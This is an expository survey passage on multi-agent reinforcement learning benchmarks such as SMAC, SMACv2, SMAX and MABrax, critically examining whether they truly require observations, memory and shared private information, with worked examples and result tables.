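The two most important tactics are focus fire and kiting. In focus fire, the whole team shoots one enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next, without wasting shots on an enemy that is already dying. In kiting, a unit retreats from a short-range enemy, turns to shoot, and retreats again. On 3s_vs_5z, the three Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps. On the corridor map, the Zealots must instead block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings can't surround them.

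In 2019, QMIX won more than 95% of its games on all five easy maps. It was the only method to make real progress on any of the five super-hard maps, and it did so on only two. A hand-written script that made the whole team attack the nearest enemy did poorly, which Samvelyan and colleagues took as a sign that the maps need more than simple focus fire.

SMAC spread quickly. It came with free implementations of five methods, and a training run took 8 to 16 hours on an ordinary graphics card. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes its popularity to its modest computing needs. By the time *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined SMAC, it had over 600 citations, and newer methods were winning almost every game on most maps.

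### Why a fixed plan can be enough

Suppose agents A and B fight enemies X and Y, with everyone in range. X and Y have 4 health each, every shot removes 1, and both agents survive for at least four steps. If both agents shoot X in steps 1 and 2 and Y in steps 3 and 4, they win. If every episode starts the same way and nothing is random, this plan wins every time, even if A and B observe nothing.

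The same holds for any task with a fixed starting state and no randomness. If the agents' policies are also deterministic, the starting state $s_0$ fixes the first joint action $\mathbf{a}_0$, which fixes the next state $s_1$, and so on to the end. Agent $i$ therefore takes the same actions $a_{i,0}, a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \dots$ in every episode, and it could get the same return by replaying them:

$$\pi_i^{\text{open}}(t) = a_{i,t}$$

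An open-loop policy depends only on the time step and the agent's identity, while a closed-loop policy also uses observations. Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so if the environment is also deterministic, an open-loop policy can do just as well as a closed-loop one.

Randomness changes this. Suppose X starts with 4 health in half of the episodes and 6 in the other half. The old plan now leaves X with 2 health when it starts with 6, and a plan that fires at X for three steps wastes two shots when it starts with 4. An agent that sees X's health can avoid both mistakes.

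### Agents that see only the clock

SMAC's maps have fixed teams and fixed starting positions, so Ellis and colleagues suspected that the maps had too little randomness to require observations. They trained open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX, which received only the time step and the agent's identity as input, and compared them with versions that also received the usual observations. The central networks used in training still received the full state. They trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

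On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, open-loop MAPPO did as well as the version with observations. On 27m_vs_30m and on 8m_vs_9m, a map outside the list of 14, it did clearly worse but still won often. It learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop QMIX did well. The only maps on which both methods failed were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

On some maps, open-loop policies performed comparably to policies with full observations, but Ellis and colleagues report that they did significantly worse overall. Li and colleagues later summarised the finding as comparable performance, which is too strong for the benchmark as a whole.

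The open-loop agents also kept the list of legal actions, which let them react to the battle in simple ways. For example, an agent that always prefers attacking enemy 3, then enemy 4, then moving east will walk until one of those enemies comes into range and then shoot. So the experiment shows that agents can do without nearly all of their observations, but it doesn't quite show that a recorded sequence of actions would win.

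The four failures are also ambiguous. Those maps may require observations, or they may have a winning sequence that the methods couldn't find without observations.

### Predicting QMIX's values with the features hidden

Ellis and colleagues also checked how much a trained QMIX team's value estimates depend on what is happening in the battle. They recorded 8,192 training episodes and 4,096 test episodes of the trained team on each map. Then they trained a new network to predict the original network's estimates while they hid some of the input, for example enemy health or all features at once. With everything hidden, the new network had only the time step to go on. Its error, as a share of the average value, was:

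$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{root-mean-square error}}{\text{mean value}}$$

On corridor, for instance, the typical error was 0.55 and the mean value 7.0, which gives 0.078.

| Map | Open-loop agents | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | Won often | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Won often | 0.061 | 0.036 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Won with QMIX only | 0.072 | 0.018 |
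| corridor | Failed | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Failed | 0.087 | 0.041 |
| 6h_vs_8z | Failed | 0.12 | 0.052 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Failed | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Ellis and colleagues conclude that the value estimates depend little on the observations. But the errors are often about twice as large with everything hidden as with nothing hidden, and four times as large on 2c_vs_64zg. The two experiments agree fairly well, since the four maps where open-loop agents failed also have the largest errors.

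A low error is also weaker evidence than it looks. Games played by a well-trained team resemble one another, so the average value at step 40 is a good guess for any particular game at that step. On corridor, the clock alone predicts the value to within about 8%, yet agents with only the clock never learned to win. To choose an action, an agent has to know which option is better, and two options may differ by much less than 8% of the total. The masking test shows that SMAC battles unfold in much the same way each time, but the open-loop test is better evidence that agents can ignore their observations. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues published a broader audit covering 37 scenarios.

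### When hidden information matters

Randomness makes observations useful, but it doesn't by itself make the task a team problem. In the example with X's uncertain health, if both A and B can see that health, each can decide alone. If only A can see it, B has to get that information from A, perhaps by watching which enemy A shoots.

Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability. One agent must observe something that

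- is relevant to what another agent does now or later,
- is unknown to that other agent, and
- can't be inferred from the other agent's own observation.

Hidden information that no agent can discover doesn't make partial observability meaningful, because teamwork can't reveal it. Without meaningful partial observability, agents can ignore or work out whatever they don't see, so the benchmark lacks the feature that makes Dec-POMDPs so hard in theory.

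Partial observability matters little in SMAC. Agents see further than they can shoot, and the two armies start close together, so a team can walk towards the enemy and shoot whatever comes into view. Most of what an agent needs is therefore in its own observation. Papers still describe the benchmark differently. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), for example, justifies its choice of a recurrent network by SMAC's "severe partial observability". Each agent does miss much of the state, but it needs little of what it misses.

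SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' successor to SMAC, randomizes teams and start positions, and open-loop policies fail on it. But *AgentMixer* (2024) compared ordinary policies on SMACv2 with a version of MAPPO that received the full state even while playing, and found about the same performance. Agents on SMACv2 have to use their own observations, but they seem to gain little from seeing what their teammates see. This is a problem for research on communication. *HiComm* (2026), for example, measures a communication method by how far it closes the gap between agents with partial views and agents that see everything, which is of little use when that gap is close to zero.

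Some researchers have changed the task to make hidden information matter. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the original SMAC unsuitable for studying partial observability and removed the enemies' types and hit points from the observations. But if no agent receives this information, agents can only infer it from how the fight goes, so the change tests inference more than information sharing.

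Maps with a scout fit the definition better. In one of them, 1o_2r_vs_4r, an Overseer and two Roaches face four Reapers (*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Only the Overseer knows where the Reapers are, according to *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025), so the Roaches need its information to find them.

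### The Extended Partial Observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues built meaningful partial observability into SMACv2 with the Extended Partial Observability challenge (EPO). Six agents fight five enemies, on one map for each of StarCraft's three races. Each enemy becomes visible like this:

1. The first agent to have the enemy within its sight range can see it normally from then on. If several agents spot it at the same step, chance picks one of them.
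2. At that moment, the environment makes a random draw for each of the other agents, which succeeds with probability $p$.
3. An agent whose draw succeeds sees the enemy whenever it is in range. An agent whose draw fails never sees that enemy for the rest of the episode, even when standing next to it.

EPO also removes the list of legal attacks. With the list, an agent could tell that an enemy it couldn't see was in range because attacking it was legal. Ellis and colleagues found little difference between $p=0$ and $p=1$ until they removed the list. Without it, an agent that orders an attack out of range does nothing in that step.

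When $p=1$, all agents see enemies as usual, and when $p=0$, only one agent can see each enemy. Agents have no channel for messages, so to focus fire at $p=0$, the agent that sees an enemy has to use its own behaviour to show the others where to shoot.

QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several of the maps at $p=1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p=0$. The results at $p=0.5$ were similar to those at $p=0$, which makes sense because focus fire by the whole team still depends on agents sharing what they observe. At $p=0.5$, an average of 2.5 of the other five agents can see a given enemy, and all five can see it in only one case out of 32.

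The difference between $p=0$ and $p=1$ is good evidence that the hidden information matters in EPO. It doesn't show how much of the difference a better method could close, because the enemy keeps shooting while agents signal through movement. The difference was smaller without the extra agent, in five against five. Ellis and colleagues suggest this is because agents were too busy with the basics of fighting for target choice to matter much. Hiding the information hurt QMIX less than MAPPO, possibly because QMIX makes better use of the full state during training.

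### What a high SMAC win rate shows

A team that wins on SMAC has usually learned to focus fire, and on 3s_vs_5z to kite. Learning this from reward alone is not trivial. On 5m_vs_6m a living agent has up to 11 actions (four moves, stop, and six attacks), so five agents have up to $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions at each step. A high win rate is real evidence that a method can discover coordinated behaviour, but little evidence that it can act on uncertain information, because on many maps the agents face almost no uncertainty.

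Results on SMAC are also weak evidence of how agents would do against other opponents. Li and colleagues point out that agents can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the built-in AI, and often do badly against an enemy that follows different rules. *MARPO* (2025) makes a similar criticism and tests on SMAC-Hard, a variant meant to check whether agents can adapt. SMACv2 has the same problem, since its agents also fight the built-in AI.

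### Scores in 2025 and 2026

SMAC remains in common use. *MAGIC* (2026) compares six methods on five SMAC maps and one SMACv2 map, with five training runs each. These are the final win rates in percent:

| Method | 3s5z | 5m_vs_6m | MMM2 | 6h_vs_8z | corridor | SMACv2, Protoss 5 vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 58.6 | 48.2 | 36.8 |
| MAPPO | 94.1 | 90.5 | 81.4 | 71.2 | 54.8 | 47.5 |
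| PMIC | 89.3 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| GradPS | 94.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 49.5 |
| SCIC | 95.2 | 91.8 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| MAGIC | 97.8 | 95.6 | 87.3 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 66.5 |

On 3s5z, where open-loop MAPPO matched the normal version, the best and worst methods differ by only 8.5 points, fewer than three games in a 32-game test. On corridor they differ by 35 points. Most of the maps that still distinguish between methods are ones where open-loop agents failed, so an average over all maps mixes informative results with uninformative ones.

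Very easy maps leave almost no room for improvement. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 98.8% win rate for plain QMIX on 3m, a battle between two teams of three Marines, in a lightweight copy of SMAC. The best of its new variants reached 99.9%, which is not a statistically significant gain.

The older methods' low scores on the harder maps may not reflect their best performance. Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both QMIX-style and MAPPO-style methods performed strongly on all SMAC maps, yet MAPPO wins only 55% of its games on corridor in the MAGIC comparison. On MMM2, *GRASP* (2026) puts MAPPO at 72% and its own method at 97%, while MAGIC's table puts MAPPO at 81%. Different training budgets or less careful tuning of the older methods could explain much of this. The game version could too, since *AIR*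 (2024) warns that results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable. A new method's lead over MAPPO in one paper's table is therefore weak evidence that it beats the best MAPPO results.

Return and win rate can give different results even when measured in the same games. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method slightly beat QMIX on return in SMACv2 but had about the same win rate. A team can earn reward for damage and kills in a battle it loses.

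SMACv2 is further from saturation than SMAC. The best result in that comparison is MAGIC's 66.5%. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) found that one method's strong results on SMAC didn't carry over to SMACv2, but the method's SMACv2 runs were much shorter than those of QMIX and MAPPO, so the ranking isn't fair.

Papers increasingly test on SMAX, the JAX version of SMAC. Half of its total reward is for damage and half is for winning, according to *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026). It has maps in the style of both SMAC and SMACv2. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, uses three maps with fixed teams and one with ten random units on each side.

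*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) estimates that its method beats MAPPO on a randomly chosen SMAX map with probability 0.94 when each run is scored by its best win rate, and 0.86 when scored by its final win rate. These probabilities don't measure how large the lead is. The paper also found that win rates fell as the researchers removed unit types from the agents' observations, so the agents used at least some of what they observed.

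On some SMAX maps, learning speed now distinguishes methods better than the final score does. *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten SMAX maps to test a method that plans ahead with a learned model. The method won nearly every game on 3s_vs_5z, and across SMAX and the cooking game Overcooked it trained about 16 times as fast as MAZero, an earlier method of the same kind.

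## Do agents need memory or their teammates' private information?

Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents won many SMAC battles without observing them. Even a task that requires observations may not require agents to remember anything or work out what their teammates have seen. In a study presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference, Tessera and colleagues checked for both requirements in 37 scenarios from MPE, SMAX, Overcooked, Hanabi and MABrax.

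They trained four kinds of team per scenario, using IPPO and MAPPO, each with feed-forward and with recurrent networks. They left MAPPO out of Overcooked V1 because the cooks see the whole kitchen, so a central critic would have no extra information. They trained each kind of team ten times, with the original benchmark's training budget and settings tuned for that scenario. Agents did not share networks.

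### Does memory raise the score?

If a task requires memory, recurrent teams should score higher than feed-forward ones. The memory gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

where $J$ is the average return in test episodes, and the two policies come from runs with the same algorithm and random seed. Each pair of runs gives one difference.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the differences are reliably above zero. It ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Suppose the recurrent team wins nine of ten pairs but loses the other by the widest margin. The loss has rank 10, so the negative ranks add up to 10. If memory made no difference, all 1,024 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and only 43 of them give a total of 10 or less. The p-value is therefore 43/1,024, or about 0.042, just under the usual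 limit of 0.05. A second loss, however small, would raise it above that limit.

### How much does an action depend on the past?

The audit uses mutual information to study how the agents use their memory, because a memory gap doesn't show this. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose an agent reaches a junction that always looks the same. Earlier it passed a sign that pointed left in half of the episodes and right in the other half. These are the probabilities of each combination of sign and turn:

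| | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Sign pointed left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sign pointed right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The formula for mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If the sign had no effect, every cell would be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The two cells where the agent follows the sign each contribute $0.4 \log_2(0.4/0.25) = 0.271$, and the other two each contribute $0.1 \log_2(0.1/0.25) = -0.132$. The total is 0.278 bits. Left and right turns are equally common, so the turn has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the sign accounts for about 28% of it. This share would be 100% for an agent that always followed the sign and 0% for one that ignored it.

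The junction looks the same every time, so the agent can only be using its memory. When the current observation varies, the calculation has to compare moments when the agent sees the same thing, then average the results over observations. This is conditional mutual information, written $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, and four of the audit's measures take this form. In the table, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, $a_i$ its current action, and $\tau_i$ its earlier observations and actions.

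| Measure | Formula | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| History-action relevance | $I(\tau_i; a_i \mid o_i)$ | The agent's past helps to predict its action, beyond what it sees now |
| Private information flow | $I(\tau_i, o_i; a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j)$ | What agent $i$ knows helps to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$ knows |
| Same-step action coupling | $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$ | Simultaneous actions fit together more closely than the observations explain |
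| Directed action information | $I(\tau_i; a_j \mid \tau_j)$, averaged over all steps | Agent $i$'s past helps to predict what $j$ does next, beyond $j$'s own past |

The audit divides each value by the remaining uncertainty about the action, so the results range from 0 to 1. Private information flow is meant to quantify Ellis and colleagues' idea of meaningful partial observability, for which they offered no measure.

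Estimates from limited data are rarely exactly zero, even when two quantities are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and repeated the calculations. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each action but breaks the connection between the actions and everything else. They counted a property as present if the real value was higher than the average shuffled value. This is a weak test, because chance alone would produce such a result about half the time. They also took the highest value among the agents and then among the four kinds of team, so one agent in one kind of team was enough for a property to count as present.

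### What the audit found

These are the numbers of scenarios in which each property appeared:

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (two players) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
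| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, 15 of them in MPE and SMAX. Only about two of the 37 tests would pass if memory never helped, so chance doesn't explain the result. History-action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, which Tessera and colleagues take to mean that agents often track the past without benefiting from it.

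In Overcooked V1 both cooks see everything, while V2 deliberately hides some information from them. Private information flow appeared in one of V1's five layouts (20%) and nine of V2's eleven (82%). The eleven include new versions of V1's five, and at least three of those new versions must have it. The researchers count the increase as evidence that the measure works. But memory helped on none of the V2 layouts, and on one of them the recurrent teams, which have memory, typically scored about 61 points lower than the feed-forward ones.

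On SMAX, private information flow appeared in two thirds of the SMAC-style maps and two thirds of the SMACv2-style maps. The paper concludes that the SMACv2 redesign may not have increased the role of private information as intended. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three SMACv2-style maps. None of the three uses the EPO rules, which hide enemies from some agents.

Agents can also coordinate within a time step or across time steps. In ten scenarios, one agent's past helped to predict another's next action even though their simultaneous actions were unrelated. In all the Overcooked V1 layouts, the agents' simultaneous actions were related, but one agent's past helped to predict another's next action in only two. This pattern fits cooks who have settled into fixed routines rather than responding to each other.

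The measures of history and private information have a flaw that shuffling can't fix. Given its current observation, a feed-forward agent's action doesn't depend on its past, so its history-action relevance should be exactly zero. But on MABrax's Ant task the audit reports 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO and only 0.02 for the recurrent version, and on one Overcooked V1 layout it reports 0.17 and 0.09, respectively. The likely cause is that the estimate accounts for the current observation only roughly. Because past observations resemble the current one, the estimate attributes some of the current observation's influence to them. Shuffling the actions removes the influence of both, so it doesn't reveal the error.

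Private information flow has the same problem in a stronger form. In a decentralised team, each agent's action depends only on its own history and on chance, so a teammate's information can't improve a prediction based on that complete history. The exact value is therefore zero for every team in the study, and the positive estimates come from accounting for the agent's own history incompletely. The contrast between the two Overcooked versions suggests that the measure still reflects something about which agents see what, but it doesn't show that agents need one another's private information in 26 of the 37 scenarios. Directed action information avoids this problem because it leaves out the current observation, through which one agent's behaviour normally affects another.

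### A score of zero on Hanabi

The audit found no significant gain from memory in Hanabi, where the memory gap was 0.28 points out of a maximum score of 25. This is surprising because people playing this card game normally have to remember clues.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, also found nearly identical scores for feed-forward and recurrent agents. It notes that the agents could see the entire discard pile, not just its top card, so they had less to remember. Memory might be useful if the agents were given different observations.

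Tessera and colleagues say that their measures describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that a stronger or weaker algorithm could give different results for the same scenario. A small memory gap means either that the task doesn't need memory or that these agents failed to learn how to use it. Tessera and colleagues give the second explanation for Hanabi.

### Three MPE tasks with different channels

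MPE is the only benchmark in the audit where every scenario met all the criteria. Its three cooperative tasks differ mainly in how information gets from one agent to another.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the **Speaker-Listener** task. The speaker can't move and observes only the colour of the target, which is one of three landmarks. The listener can move but can't observe which landmark is the target. According to *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), the speaker has three possible messages, and both agents receive the negative squared distance between the listener and the target as their reward.

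Several standard methods failed this speaker-listener task in 2017. The speaker always sent the same message, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle of the landmarks, which is sensible when the target is unknown. MADDPG, which trains each agent with a critic that sees everyone's observations and actions, got the listener to the target 84% of the time. In the audit, recurrent MAPPO agents had their highest directed action information on this task (above 0.15), because the listener depends on the speaker throughout.

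In Simple Reference, both agents can move and talk, and each sees the other's goal. They have ten possible messages, so the information they need is available at every step. History-action relevance fell during training to about 0.06, the lowest of the three tasks, and the two measures of influence between agents were also low.

**Simple Spread** is the cooperative navigation task, in which agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages. Each agent sees where the landmarks and the other agents are, but not where the others are heading. An agent that remembers its teammates' last positions can at least tell which way they are moving. History-action relevance and private information flow were both highest in this task.

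The training algorithm was the same each time, so the differences come from the tasks. Adding random noise to the observations of feed-forward IPPO agents hurt performance more on Simple Spread than on Simple Reference, which fits the finding that the current observation predicted the agents' actions better on Simple Spread.

The memory gaps were 14.8 on Speaker-Listener, 6.5 on Simple Reference and 2.5 on Simple Spread. These gaps aren't comparable across tasks, because the rewards differ, and they don't show that the tasks require memory. On Speaker-Listener, the speaker can repeat the right message at every step and the listener can follow the latest one, so a pair without memory could do almost as well as any other. The large gap there more likely means that recurrent agents learned the task more easily.

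Some of the gap may come from the training set-up. Under the audit's default settings for MPE, feed-forward MAPPO ran 128 copies of the environment in parallel and recurrent MAPPO ran 16. Both trained for 10 million steps in total, so the recurrent version got about 4,900 rounds of updates and the feed-forward version about 610. Both versions of IPPO used 16 copies, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

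*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) describes MPE's decentralised tasks as fully observable. That is nearly true of Simple Spread but not of Speaker-Listener, where the target is hidden from the listener. MPE's perfect record in the audit therefore doesn't make it a demanding test of hidden information.

### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues built a small game in 2025 to test whether agents learn to predict their teammates. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and guesses what the others are choosing. Each agent observes only what its two neighbours did one step earlier. The agents share a reward based on how many guesses are correct.

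The researchers trained IPPO agents that received these observations and "blind" agents that received nothing, not even their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed script.

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after replacing two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sighted | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward, sighted | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
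| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well because the game doesn't force any agent to vary its action. If every agent always chooses action 2 and always guesses 2, every guess is right. The trained agents settled into fixed conventions like this, which agents they haven't trained with don't share.

The scripted partners repeat one action for a few steps, then move to the next, for instance 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. They start each episode at a random point in the cycle. The sighted agents could see their neighbours' last moves but did no better with the new partners than the blind agents, so they had evidently not learned to use what they saw.

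The next experiment is more informative, because a sharp drop with unfamiliar partners is not surprising. The researchers trained agents from scratch alongside two scripted partners. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. The same learning method can therefore produce agents that use their observations and memory if the task offers no easier way to score.

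### One robot, several agents

Peng and colleagues created Multi-Agent MuJoCo by dividing the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. In the half-cheetah task, for example, six agents can each control one joint. Each agent sees its own joints and any others within $k$ connections, where $k$ is a setting, so with $k=0$ it sees only its own. The team receives the reward from the original single-robot task, which is usually forward speed plus smaller terms, such as a penalty for large forces. Hiding the other joints makes the task partially observable, but the goal is the same as when one program controls the whole body.

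MABrax, the JAX version, has five of these tasks, with the robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. In 2025 Tessera and colleagues trained blind agents on them. These agents didn't receive the time step, unlike the open-loop agents on SMAC, but they still earned non-trivial returns on several tasks.

The reward could partly explain why blind agents do reasonably well. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the Ant and Hopper rewards include a constant 1 per step, so a robot can earn reward without moving forward. Walking is also repetitive, and a recurrent network can produce a rhythm without any input. Observations may still help agents walk well, but a moderate score on MABrax is poor evidence of teamwork under partial information.

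Memory also seems to matter little. In the audit it helped on one task out of five, and on Ant the recurrent teams typically scored about 1,028 points lower. Tessera and colleagues suggest that a robot's current joint angles and speeds already determine the best forces to apply. Peng and colleagues themselves used feed-forward networks on these tasks, although they used recurrent ones on SMAC.

The audit found private information flow on all five MABrax tasks. But the joints belong to one body, so one agent's readings reveal a lot about another's situation, and a rough estimate can easily count that overlap as private knowledge. The original suite's two-agent Reacher task, which MABrax doesn't include, is a better test because an arm has to touch a target that only one of the agents can see.

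### Why does memory help on SMAX?

Memory helped on all nine SMAX versions of the old SMAC maps. This seems to conflict with the open-loop experiment on SMAC, especially on the easy maps. The median memory gap was 1.24 on 2s3z and 1.17 on 3s5z, two maps where open-loop MAPPO matched normal MAPPO on SMAC. It was only 0.17 on 6h_vs_8z, where the open-loop agents failed.

One possible explanation is that recurrent agents use their memory to count time steps. Open-loop agents knew the time step, so they could follow a schedule such as "shoot enemy 1 until step 12, then enemy 2". Rutherford and colleagues don't list the time step among the observations for SMAX, so a feed-forward agent there can't follow a schedule, but a recurrent agent can by counting steps. Memory could then raise the score even if agents don't need to remember anything about the battle. This could be tested with a control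 from *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a single-agent memory benchmark, which gives the time step to a network without memory. If such agents matched the recurrent ones on SMAX, the two findings would agree.

SMAX is also a different simulator from SMAC. Sight and attack ranges vary between units in SMAX but are the same for every unit in SMAC. SMAC's enemy units walk to a fixed place and attack whatever they meet on the way, while SMAX's search for their opponents, so a fixed plan that beats SMAC's enemies may lose to SMAX's. Rutherford and colleagues found 10m_vs_11m significantly harder in SMAX and 3s_vs_5z much easier, so results on one version of a map may not hold on the other.

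A third possibility is that recurrent networks learn better whether or not anything is hidden. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, found this in single-agent robot control. Recurrent agents that saw only part of the state often beat memoryless agents that saw all of it, for example on Ant and Walker with velocities hidden from the recurrent agents. Memory can't have given them information that the other agents lacked, so the advantage must have come from the network or its training. The audit tried to rule this out by also requiring agents to use their history, but that requirement excluded no scenarios.

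Tao and colleagues recommend changing only the information agents receive. They call a task memory-improvable if agents score higher when they see more of the state, with the same algorithm and network size. In Battleship, they compare an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit with one that sees a record of all its shots. On SMAX, this would mean training the same feed-forward network twice, once with the usual observations and once with a record of everything the agent has seen so far. If the network with the record scored as well as the recurrent agents, remembering the battle would help on SMAX.

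## Does procedural generation test whether agents generalise?

Agents can win many SMAC battles with a fixed plan because every episode on a map starts the same way. Procedural generation prevents this by making the episodes differ. Skrynnik and colleagues trace the argument for it to Procgen (2020), a benchmark for single agents, and recommend it as a way to stop agents from overfitting to a fixed set of training problems. In feature tables, generalisation is a single column, but a tick there can stand for three different things:

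- Random start positions: the map and the teams stay the same, but agents or goals start somewhere else in each episode.
- New instances of the same kind: an algorithm creates new maps or teams, with the same probabilities in training and in the test.
- New kinds of instance: the test uses maps or teams that the training algorithm would not produce, such as city streets after training in mazes.

### One team, three scores

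Suppose researchers generate 200 mazes and train a team on them. They then measure how often all the agents reach their goals on three sets of maps. The numbers are invented:

| Test maps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The 200 training mazes, with new start and goal positions | 90% |
| 200 new mazes from the same generator | 70% |
| 200 city maps | 40% |

The team's 90% score shows that it can cope with new start positions. It scored 20 points lower on the new mazes because part of what it learned, such as which corridors are dead ends, holds only for the 200 training mazes. Training on more mazes would probably shrink this gap. If the generator made a new maze for every training episode, the team would have no fixed set to memorise, and its training score would already measure how well it does on new mazes.

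The further drop of 30 points is harder to interpret, because city maps may be unfamiliar to the team or more difficult. To separate these effects, the researchers could train a second team on city maps, with the same method and budget, and test it on other city maps. If the second team scored 55%, city maps would be 15 points harder than mazes, and the other 15 points would be due to training the first team on the wrong kind of map.

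### How SMACv2 generates a battle

SMACv2 has 15 scenarios: five team sizes (5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23) for each of StarCraft's three races. Before each episode, the environment draws the units of a team at random with these probabilities:

| Race | 45% | 45% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker | Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine | Marauder | Medivac |
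| Zerg | Zergling | Hydralisk | Baneling |

Ellis and colleagues made the units in the last column rare because they distort the game. Colossi are so powerful that they decide the battle, and Medivacs heal but can't attack. Banelings explode on contact, and in battles with many of them the agents learned to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow themselves up.

If the teams are the same size, both sides get the same units. Otherwise the enemy also gets a few extra units, drawn with the same probabilities.

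The environment then places the units in one of two ways. In a "reflect" start, the agents' units appear at random places on one side of the map, and the enemy's positions mirror theirs. In a "surround" start, the agents' units appear in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit's true ranges from StarCraft II, but sets a minimum attack range of 2 because attacking with close-combat units was too difficult otherwise.

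The generator can produce only 21 different compositions for a team of five units from three types, and two of them (three of one common type and two of the other) make up 37% of episodes. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a training run of 10 million steps contains 100,000 episodes. Every composition then comes up at least 20 times on average, except for a team made up entirely of the rare unit, which comes up about once. The agents have therefore already played as nearly every team in the test, and test episodes differ from training mostly in where the units stand.

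### What SMACv2's randomness changed

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO, IPPO and an open-loop version of MAPPO for 10 million steps, with three runs each. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any map. This is strong evidence that SMACv2 fixed the main problem with SMAC.

The other methods won roughly even shares of games on the maps with equal teams, but very few on the maps where the enemy has extra units, especially at 20 against 23. The Zerg maps were hardest for all of them. QMIX was generally the best method, but MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended, so a longer run could change the order.

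The masking test from SMAC gave a similar result. On SMAC, hiding all the features raised the error in predicting QMIX's value estimates by at most 0.07 of the average value. On the SMACv2 maps with five units a side, it raised the error by 0.12 for Protoss, 0.15 for Terran and 0.18 for Zerg.

Ellis and colleagues then removed the new features one at a time and trained MAPPO on the five-unit maps:

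- Without random start positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of its games.
- With only "reflect" starts or only "surround" starts, the win rate was about the same as with both.
- With less varied teams, the game became easier, though how much easier depended on the units. Teams of close-combat units did better because the enemy AI chases them and leaves its position.
- With SMAC's uniform ranges, the game became only slightly easier.
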